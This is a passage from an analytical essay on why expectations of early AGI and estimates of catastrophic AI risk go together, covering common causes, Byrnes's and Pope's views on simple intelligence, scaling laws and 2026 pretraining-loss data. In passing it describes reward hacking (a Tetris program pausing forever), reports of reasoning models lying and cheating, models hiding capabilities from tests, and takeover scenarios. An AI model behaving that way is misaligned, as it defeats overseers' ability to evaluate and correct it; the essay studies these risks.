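The same caution applies to published forecasts of risk by arrival date. *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gives figures of 50% for arrival in 2025–29, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for 2060–99. These are apparently the site's combined forecast. They mix the danger of having less time with whatever early arrival would reveal about AI. Someone whose expected date moves from 2050 to 2035 because of news about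 chips has learned only about the first of these, so the full 12-point difference between those periods may not apply to their risk estimate.

Most news mixes the two explanations or leaves the cause unclear. If a person's probability of early arrival goes to 74% and they think chips and the driver are equally likely explanations, they should average the two answers, which gives a risk of about 24.7%. Arguing about how likely each explanation is is often more useful than arguing about the size of the timeline change.

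### Seeing AGI arrive early

Suppose AGI arrives early and nobody knows why. The person's probability for the driver rises from 50% to 80%, and their risk estimate rises by 10.9 points to 29.2%. Their probability of early arrival has risen by 50 points, so the slope is 0.22. That is about five times the slope for chip news. It is less than half the slope for driver news, because AGI could have come early even if intelligence is complicated.

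If the person had already heard about the chips, early arrival would tell them less, as in the example of the nephew's bug. Their probability for the driver would go only to 61%, and their risk estimate to 23.6%.

A government could force AGI to arrive early or late for reasons unrelated to how simple intelligence is. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern, 2016) defines an intervention as an outside cause that sets a variable's value and is independent of that variable's usual causes. Nobody would learn anything about the driver from an intervention on the date, so the driver's probability would stay at 50%. The risk would be 20.5% if the government forced early arrival and 14% if it forced late arrival. In this example, a policy of delay would therefore lower the risk from 18.3% to 14%, whereas merely seeing AGI arrive late would lower the estimate to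 7.4%.

The advice to "update less than the correlation suggests" is therefore right only for news that changes when AGI arrives without bearing on the belief behind both short timelines and high risk estimates, such as news about chips. Early AGI is partly evidence for that belief, so someone who sees it arrive should raise their risk estimate more than they would on news about chips, but less than they would on direct evidence that intelligence is simple.

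### If early arrival is dangerous in itself

All of this assumes that timelines have a small direct effect on risk, but researchers know little about its real size. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that far more work had apparently gone into estimating timelines than into how they affect risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, lists several reasons to expect a lower risk of AI takeover if AGI comes later. Governments and philanthropists would spend more on prevention. Science and philosophy would have eight or eighteen more years to progress if AGI came in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027. Takeoff would probably be slower, leaving more time for weaker, trusted AIs to help people control stronger ones.

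The argument about takeoff relies partly on a common cause, since if improvements in AI are hard to find, AGI comes later and takeoff is slower. A person whose timeline shortened only because of chips has learned nothing about how hard improvements are to find, so they should leave that argument out of b. The arguments about money and knowledge still apply to them.

Forethought also gives a reason why the direct effect could run the other way. Today's AIs learn from human writing, which may make it easier to give them human values than AIs trained from scratch to win at strategy games. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from today's methods. If this outweighed the other considerations, b would be negative, and chip news that shortened a person's timeline should make them slightly less worried. Forethought still thinks it "quite likely" that risk is lower on longer timelines overall.

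Changing two of the invented numbers so that timing matters a great deal shows how much depends on this. If the driver is true, the chance of catastrophe is still 35% with early AGI but now only 5% with late AGI. If the driver is false, the chance is now 25% with early AGI and still 3% with late AGI. The starting risk is almost unchanged.

| | Small direct effect | Large direct effect |
|---|---|---|
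| Risk at the start | 18.3% | 18.2% |
| Risk after chip news | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Risk if the old conditional risks are kept | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Risk after driver news | 30.1% | 26.8% |
| Slope for chip news | 0.045 | 0.24 |
| Slope across people | 0.49 | 0.36 |

When the direct effect is large, chip news adds 5.7 points to the risk estimate and driver news adds 8.6, so it matters much less which kind a person has heard. Using the slope across people after chip news would still overestimate the change, but by about half instead of elevenfold. Keeping the old conditional risks also works fairly well in this version, and is within 1.5 points of the right answer for both kinds of news.

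The direct effect can also depend on which worlds the news affects. In the first version of the example, early arrival added 10 points if the driver was true and 3 if it was false. The chip news had a slope of only 0.045 because it mostly brought AGI forward in the worlds where early arrival added 3 points. News that brought AGI forward equally in all worlds would have a slope of 0.065.

### What would refute a pure common-cause account

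On a pure common-cause account, b is zero and timelines have no effect on risk. The example becomes one if the chance of catastrophe is 33% when the driver is true and 3.6% when it is false, regardless of when AGI arrives. The starting risk is still 18.3%, driver news still raises it to 30.1%, and the slope across people is still 0.49. The only difference is that chip news no longer changes the risk. No one could distinguish this version from the original using a survey that asked only about timelines and risk, however many people answered, or using the weak correlation among the AI safety summit's attendees.

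Jeffrey discusses a real hypothesis with the same structure, which the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously in the 1950s. It holds that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jeffrey assumes that a smoker has a 30% chance of having the harmful version of the gene, and that 90% of smokers with it will keep smoking, compared with 50% of those without it. He also assumes that the chance of cancer is 20% for people with the harmful version and 1% for everyone else. A smoker who believed all this would put their chance of cancer at 9.3% if they kept smoking and 2.5% if they quit, even though quitting would do nothing to prevent cancer if the hypothesis were true.

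Smoking does cause lung cancer, so Fisher was wrong to attribute the link between them to shared genes. One way to test his idea is to compare identical twins of whom only one smokes. Because they have the same genes, the smoker would be no more likely to get cancer than the non-smoker if Fisher were right. The equivalent test for AI needs people who agree on every belief that might drive both estimates but have different timelines, perhaps because they disagree about chip production. If those with shorter timelines still give higher estimates of conditional risk, the pure common-cause account is false.

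They must agree on every driver because controlling for only one of two common causes leaves the effects correlated through the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Survey questions that reduce degrees of belief in a common cause to yes or no can also leave a link between timelines and risk even when there is no direct effect. Suppose a survey asks people only whether they think the driver is more likely true than not, and two people say yes, one with a probability of 60% and the other with 90%. In the pure common-cause version, the first would put early arrival at 56% and risk at 21.2%, and the second would put them at 74% and 30.1%. A researcher who treated the two as agreeing about the driver would see a link and mistake it for a direct effect.

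Asking one person for their risk estimate with and without a delay caused by a chip shortage avoids both problems, because the person holds every driver fixed, including those no researcher has thought of. The difference between the two answers is that person's estimate of b, which may be wrong.

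## Does a belief that general intelligence is simple drive both?

The worked example above was based on the assumption that people who think general intelligence rests on a compact algorithm also think both early AGI and catastrophe more likely, but some people who hold this belief don't fit that pattern. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for the belief in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and thinks catastrophe likely, but expects AGI later than most people in the field. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks human intelligence and human values both come from simple learning processes, and puts the risk of doom at about 5%.

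### The hypothesis and its evidence

The hypothesis is that one short learning procedure, given enough experience, can pick up any skill people have. The finished mind would still be complex, because it would hold a huge amount of knowledge, as an adult brain does.

Byrnes's first piece of evidence is the size of the genome. It has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so the genes must specify a way of learning. The second is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random. In an experiment that supports this, neuroscientists rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally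 handles sound, and cells there learned to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

The evolutionary record also seems to support the view that general intelligence is simple. Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor only six or seven million years ago, and they share about 99% of the DNA letters in the matching parts of their genomes. Humans also used the same brain design to invent farming, physics and rockets, none of which helped our ancestors survive on the African savannah.

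This evidence is weaker than it looks. The size of the genome only sets an upper limit on complexity, and 750 megabytes could hold nearly 20 million lines of computer code, enough to describe something very complicated. People with brains much like ours also lived for a few hundred thousand years before farming began about 12,000 years ago. Physics required writing, instruments and centuries of other people's results, so it is partly due to accumulated culture.

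### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might build an AI that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly, with little computing power. Much of his case rested on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, but humans can do far more than three or four times as much, including travel to the Moon.

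Hanson thought that a mind is powerful because it contains many good tools and a lot of knowledge. In the debate he praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than two decades typing common-sense facts into a computer, for recognising how much a mind has to know. He argued that new tools mostly arrive as small improvements in many places, and that organisations copy them or buy them from each other. A team working alone would therefore fall behind teams that shared their work, and no single AI would suddenly leave the rest behind.

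Hanson's picture leads to long timelines as well as low risk, because a vast collection of tools takes a long time to build. He later asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years, and the typical answer was 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total, an estimate that now looks far too long. Yudkowsky's picture is mainly about how sudden the change will be. It doesn't clearly imply a date, and he has mostly declined to give one.

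Paul Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument differently. He argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so those abilities came late and all at once in humans. Companies aim for useful abilities from the start, so he expects them to produce many partly general systems along the way.

Both sides can cite language models as evidence. The transformer, the network design behind them, is simple, and Pope notes that it also learned to recognise images, play games and process audio with almost no changes. But it became useful only after training on a large part of what people have written, which seems to fit Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

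### From simplicity to an early date

The argument for short timelines runs as follows:

1. General intelligence rests on a compact learning algorithm.
2. Finding a compact algorithm takes an idea more than it takes money or computing power, so a few people could do it.
3. Many people are looking for it.
4. So somebody will probably find it soon.

The last step doesn't follow. A simple algorithm can take a long time to find, so the premises support only the conclusion that somebody *might* find it soon. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance of finding it in any given year (an invented figure). They would have a 40% chance of finding it within ten years, but also a 21% chance of still looking after thirty. Someone who thinks AGI depends on an undiscovered idea should therefore give a wide range of dates, because they can't narrow it down by following a trend, as someone who thinks AGI depends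 on computing power can.

Byrnes's timeline is wide in this way. In June 2025 *Foom & Doom 1* put superintelligence, which Byrnes defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain, "probably" 5 to 25 years away (2030 to 2050). It could take only five years because language models went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, and the next kind of AI would not have to wait for giant data centres. It could take 25 because hard problems can stay unsolved that long. The middle of the range, 2040, is later than at least three-quarters of the dates that attendees of the 2026 AI safety summit gave, though their dates were for AI that can do more than 90% of jobs.

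Byrnes's dates are late by the field's standards because he thinks language models lack the simple core and will never reach superintelligence, however much companies scale them up. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. A belief in a simple core therefore shortens a person's timeline only if they also think somebody has found it or is about to.

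### From simplicity to catastrophe

The argument for high risk needs more premises:

1. Once researchers have the core idea, AI will go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.
2. It will become superhuman in every domain at about the same time.
3. Governments will have little warning and few places to intervene.
4. The AI's goals will conflict with people's.

In defense of the first premise, Byrnes estimates that it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new kind of AI's first impressive results to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems and people do millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. In calendar time, Byrnes expects it to take zero to two years. He compares this with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program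 to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes little more. He adds that if researchers got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

The second premise follows from the one-brain-design argument. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm with a few hours of practice, without any change to the brain's design. Byrnes expects AGI to learn new tasks in the same way, so no one would need to spend years adapting it to each industry.

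For the third premise, computing power matters most. Byrnes guesses that training human-level AI from scratch will take something like one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks, which is consistent with his guess, since ten such chips at full speed would perform that many operations in about three weeks. Regulators can find a giant data centre but could not keep track of everyone with ten chips, and Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups would be able to train a superintelligence. Because the work is so cheap, developers would also have little reason to sell early versions, so the public might see nothing before superintelligence arrived.

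A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes the step from "simple" to "sudden", arguing that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet took many years to develop. The commenter expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient, so companies would first run them on huge clusters, probably combined with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would have used a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. The commenter also disagrees with the post about the history of board games. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and even AlphaZero would need perhaps 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman.

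Byrnes's general reply to gradualists is that something specific has to slow progress down, and he can't see what. The commenter suggests the time it takes to make a new algorithm as efficient as the brain. Byrnes's treatment of this stage seems to me the weakest point in the case for a sudden jump, because his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years assumes that researchers will get past it before anyone notices the method.

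None of the first three premises gives the AI a reason to harm anyone. Byrnes argues for the premise about goals separately, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Byrnes argues that language models learn by predicting human text, so they mostly do what a person would do in the same situation, which includes showing ordinary decency. Byrnes therefore does not think the niceness of current models is mainly a cover for scheming. A brain-like AI, however, would learn only how the world works from watching people. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but this would give it a reason to queue only if it already wanted ice cream.

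A brain-like AI's goals would come from its reward function, code that scores what happens to it. Programs often find loopholes in such code. One that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Humans have inborn social drives that make kindness and fitting in feel good, but nobody knows how to write those drives as code. Byrnes concludes that, without a conceptual breakthrough, this kind of AI would be callous, and he calls it over-optimistic to put the risk of doom at 50% or less.

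Pope also starts from simplicity but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks powerful thinking comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data, and that human values form in much the same way, on principles similar to those of today's deep learning. If so, developers can shape an AI's values through its training data and rewards, without writing those values down. Pope also thinks developers already use the simple process, that progress with it has been fast but smooth, and that new methods will probably work with existing safety techniques. His 5% estimate dates from 2023.

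Byrnes and the commenter on his essay disagree about whether the AI that matters will get its values from human data, and a belief in a simple core of intelligence does not settle the question. The commenter thinks developers could mix imitation of people into almost any method, which would make a new kind of AI less alien. Byrnes thinks the mixture would work worse than the brain-like method alone.

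### Would someone have found it already?

One objection to a hidden simple core is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, but he gives examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody has proved it despite a $1 million prize, perhaps only because it is hard, and a proof might still turn out to be elegant.

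Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

The proof supports Byrnes on one point, since an answer existed that neither the prize nor 167 years of effort had uncovered. But few people doubted that the hypothesis had a proof. The dispute about intelligence is over whether a *short* answer exists, and the evidence on that is mixed.

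Alpöge's proof ran to about 17 million lines of code, which would nearly fill the genome. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts a written version at about 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports one number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof looks more like Hanson's accumulated tools than like a simple idea such as putting wheels on a suitcase.

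Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with 300,000, which is still less than 2% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the shorter version passed every check. By 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) had a short derivation for human readers, but it leaves one essential bound unproved.

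So far, the proof looks like a fairly compact argument that relies on many of other people's results. If general intelligence is like that, the last step might be small, but nobody could take it until others had built the tools. Several groups would then probably get there at about the same time, so a lone team would be less likely to have a decisive lead. However, one theorem is weak evidence about learning algorithms, and it doesn't affect Byrnes's main reply to the objection, which is that the human cortex already shows that such an algorithm exists.

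The proof matters more for how long a hidden idea is likely to stay hidden. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that in July forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and that a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Byrnes had predicted that language models would help find the next kind of AI only in the way that software libraries do. Alpöge describes more help than that. He guided the work to the right setting over several months, but says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

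If AI raised the yearly chance of finding a simple learning algorithm from 5% to 25%, the chance of finding it within ten years would rise from 40% to 94%. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including ways to make better AI. By Byrnes's estimates, such tests would take only a couple of weeks on ten chips. But he also expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so an automated search that kept only the best performers might discard it.

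Faster searching also makes failure more informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden simple algorithm exists. After three years without success, that estimate should fall only to 46% if searchers had a 5% chance each year of finding the algorithm if it existed, but to 30% if they had a 25% chance. Byrnes has not changed his mind so far, and two weeks after the proof he repeated in *My AGI safety research* (2026) that the secret of human intelligence is a fairly uniform learning algorithm, different from language models and more powerful.

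### What the belief explains

A belief in a simple core that nobody has found yet explains high risk estimates better than it explains short timelines, and it could even reverse the usual link between them. If believers gave early AGI a 30% chance because they thought current methods wouldn't lead to it, and everyone else gave it 50%, the conditional risks from the worked example would imply a 28% risk of catastrophe for believers and 4.5% for everyone else. The people with longer timelines would then be more worried. If a few of the summit's attendees thought as Byrnes does, they would have weakened the correlation there.

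Even for estimates of risk, a belief in simplicity leaves a lot unexplained. Byrnes and Pope both think that intelligence comes from a simple learning process, but their estimates of doom differ at least tenfold (neither estimate is for a specific period). They disagree about where an AI's values come from and whether that learning process is already in use. Most people in the field who expect AGI soon agree with Pope that it is, whatever they think about the source of an AI's values.

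## Does belief in scaling raise or lower estimates of risk?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more computation and data will turn roughly current methods into AGI. People who accept it expect AGI sooner, but they disagree about whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely.

### Scaling laws

Companies train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the stage that scaling laws describe, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

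Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that gave every correct token a 10% probability would have a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.69 if it gave each one 50%.

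In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as the network, the training data and the computation grow. The online textbook *Scaling Laws* explains that the curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude, so a company can fit it to small, cheap models before committing a year of computing time to a large one.

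*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses a later version of the law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by ten always shrinks its term by the same factor. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives these figures:

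| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1× | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100× | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000× | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000× | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much computation as the one before and halves the loss that more training can still remove. Progress along the curve is predictable, but the computation required grows very quickly.

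The law covers only how well a model predicts. The scaling hypothesis adds the claim that a model with a low loss can run a company or do research. The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for it in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. Branwen argued that once researchers have a network design they can apply to almost anything, they can train larger and larger versions, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. A person can accept the law and reject the hypothesis, for example because they think some abilities need a different kind of learning.

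### Money, chips and dates

If the scaling hypothesis is true, when AGI arrives depends on how fast companies can buy chips and build data centres, and people can extrapolate both. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times the computation of today's largest training run, and companies use four times as much computation each year (both figures are invented). AGI would then arrive in about five years. If it needs a million times as much, it would arrive in about ten. So two people whose estimates of the computation required differ by a factor of a thousand would disagree by only about five years on the date.

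Spending cannot grow at that rate for long, so by the same reasoning AGI may take much longer if it doesn't arrive while spending is rising fast. Each further hundredfold increase would take many more years. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much computation is enough, so someone who believes in scaling but thinks AGI needs a trillion times more computation can have a long timeline.

Even pretraining progress depends on more than money and chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and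 that better designs probably contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible. Still, if most of the gains came from data, progress could slow when companies run out of good text, unless AI-written text can replace it.

### A faster fall in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its pretrained models on some of its own code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use this measure to set shared safety limits. The table below converts some of the losses into a typical probability for the correct token. The losses are much lower than those in the table above because the test text is different.

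| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI would take more than three years to get from 0.76 to 0.69 at the old pace, compared with five or six months at the new one.

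The scaling law alone doesn't predict this, because when computation grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall by less each year. Either OpenAI used far more computation than usual or its methods improved a lot.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the sharp bend in the line is mostly delayed progress. The loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year since GPT-4. At that rate it would reach 0.69 in about a year and a half, which is half the time implied by the old pace but three times that implied by the new one.

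Toby Ord worries that the bend may come from how OpenAI measured loss, since recent models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that for models with public weights, loss tracked ability about equally well on code, web text and other material. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, although Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

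The effect of the acceleration on a risk estimate depends on its cause. If OpenAI was catching up, the news is like the chip news in the worked example, because it suggests AGI will arrive sooner but is little evidence about what AGI will be like. If AI systems found the improvements, the news is also evidence about how suddenly AI might advance.

### Why scaling might raise a risk estimate

Pachocki writes that modern AI gets its intelligence from a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than people might think. Programmers who write software by hand can say what each part is for, but developers of a language model choose only the network design, the data and the training objective. Training then sets billions of numbers that nobody can read as a plan of how the system works. If AGI comes this way, its developers may have no direct way to check what it is trying to do.

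This argument gives a reason to think scaling is riskier than writing an intelligent program that people understand. But someone who doubts scaling because they expect a different learning algorithm should expect the resulting system to be just as hard to understand, so the argument gives them no reason to think scaling is riskier.

A second worry is that new abilities can appear unexpectedly. OpenAI's loss fell smoothly enough to forecast, but Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. Models that typically gave the correct token a probability only about ten percentage points higher were solving open problems in mathematics. A company could therefore train a model with a dangerous ability before it has a test for that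 ability or any protection against it. Testing each new model before using it would help, provided that the model does not hide what it can do.

A known recipe also encourages companies to race. Companies hesitate to spend $10 billion on a method that might fail, but if the returns are predictable, every company with enough money has a reason to spend it before its rivals do. A company that would rather go slowly can't safely do so alone. Pachocki's proposal is partly meant to solve this problem. Companies would promise not to cross common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A race makes AGI arrive sooner and leaves less time for safety work, so it could produce part of the link between short timelines and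 high risk.

### Why it might lower one

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that researchers who expect language models to reach superintelligence tend to think doom less likely than he does, and he attributes the disagreement, in short, to that expectation. This is his impression of colleagues, not a survey result, and the estimates he finds over-optimistic, 50% or less, range from negligible to alarming. But these colleagues also have shorter timelines than Byrnes, so the pattern runs against the usual link between short timelines and high estimates of risk.

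One source of their optimism is that progress along a scaling curve is gradual. If halving the removable loss takes a hundred times the computation, nobody can go overnight from a model that seems harmless to one that can take over the world just by making it bigger. Researchers can study weaker models first, and governments can anticipate stronger ones. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

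Gradual progress isn't guaranteed, however, because companies don't always use improvements as soon as they find them. If gw is right, OpenAI stood still for two years and then made up the lost ground within months. A deliberate limit on loss could have the same effect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, so a company that broke it could catch up very quickly. They still favour the limit because the delay would provide more time.

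Another reason for optimism is that language models learn human concepts from human text, so people can tell them what they want in plain English instead of formally defining "helpful" or "harmless" in code. A model could understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it, but Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that much of a model's behaviour also comes from pretraining.

He illustrates this with a difficult proof and partly made-up numbers. A network with random parameters would have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of writing the correct proof. The probability would rise to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on people's ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining therefore provides about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95%. (Byrnes says 99%, but calls the numbers a guess.) On this basis, he expects ordinary decency from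 today's models.

The last reason is that only a few companies can afford giant data centres, and governments can find them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that scaling through pretraining made advanced AI transparent, predictable and centralised, so regulators could track computation and energy use. A few companies could also agree on limits more easily than many could. This is an advantage over a world in which anyone with a few chips can train a superintelligence, but only if governments use it.

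### When training relies less on imitation

All three reasons for optimism are about pretraining, but much recent progress has come from other sources. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

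Other companies' models show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when the leading companies turned to reasoning models. Ivanov separated gains due to pretraining from other gains in 19 public-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on that index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best public-weight models overall. So about 52% of the pace remained without better pretraining (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the most advanced private models.

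Byrnes explains why this shift could be dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after pretraining, 20 parts of a model's behaviour are reliably decent for every one part that looks decent but would turn against people given the chance. Training that rewards pleasant answers rewards both kinds equally, so the second stays at about 5%. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks rewards success by any means. If that made the second kind five times as common relative to the first, its share would rise to 20%. Byrnes gives no numbers, but he expects the change to go in this direction.

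His evidence is thin. He cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did, but he concedes that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and that companies can fix these bugs. His stronger claim is that if language models ever reach superintelligence, they will have had far more training for competence and far less influence from human text, so the niceness of today's models is weak evidence of how those systems would behave.

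Reinforcement learning weakens the argument from visibility too. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage, so a company could make a model much more capable while its published loss stayed the same. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument from data centres less, because training on hard problems requires models to generate enormous numbers of attempted answers, which takes many chips that governments can still count. Rules that count only the computation used in pretraining would miss this computation.

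The 2026 figures complicate this, because pretraining has begun to improve quickly again. If pretraining supplies a growing share of new abilities, imitation might matter more than Byrnes feared. But that depends on what the models imitate. Patel and Han say that companies widely use synthetic data (text that AI systems write for training). A model that learns from the output of models trained by reinforcement learning could pick up their habits along with their skills, so a lower loss doesn't show that a model is more like a person.

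### What this does to the link across people

Coming to believe in scaling should usually shorten a person's timeline, but whether it raises or lowers their risk estimate depends on which arguments they accept. In an invented example, everyone thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving early if the scaling hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Early arrival adds no danger of its own. Worriers, who focus on opaque systems and races, put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Optimists, who focus on human text and data centres, put it at 10% if true and 20% if false.

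| | 80% sure of scaling | 20% sure of scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AGI | 60% | 30% |
| Worrier's risk estimate | 22% | 13% |
| Optimist's risk estimate | 12% | 18% |

People with shorter timelines give risk estimates 9 points higher among worriers and 6 points lower among optimists. In a group with equal numbers of all four kinds of people, the average difference is only 1.5 points and the correlation is about 0.19. A survey of this group would find a weak link, even though belief in scaling changes everyone's risk estimate considerably.

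Whether belief in scaling goes with higher or lower risk estimates therefore depends on who is compared. In Field's survey, safety researchers were more likely than other experts to think existing methods can produce AGI, and they were also the most worried, so belief in scaling appears to raise risk estimates when professions are compared. It appears to lower them when Byrnes is compared with his colleagues in AI safety. The pattern in Field's survey is probably due partly to who chooses to work on safety.

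Belief in scaling can also hide a link that other beliefs create between short timelines and high risk estimates. It accounts for much of the variation in timelines, but it raises some people's risk estimates and lowers others'. The disagreement about chip production in the earlier example had a similar effect, halving the slope across people. To find the effect of another belief, such as that intelligence is simple, a researcher would have to compare people who agree about scaling and ask them whether they expect future models to get their behaviour mainly from human text or from rewards.

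## Does the comparison with evolution support both beliefs?

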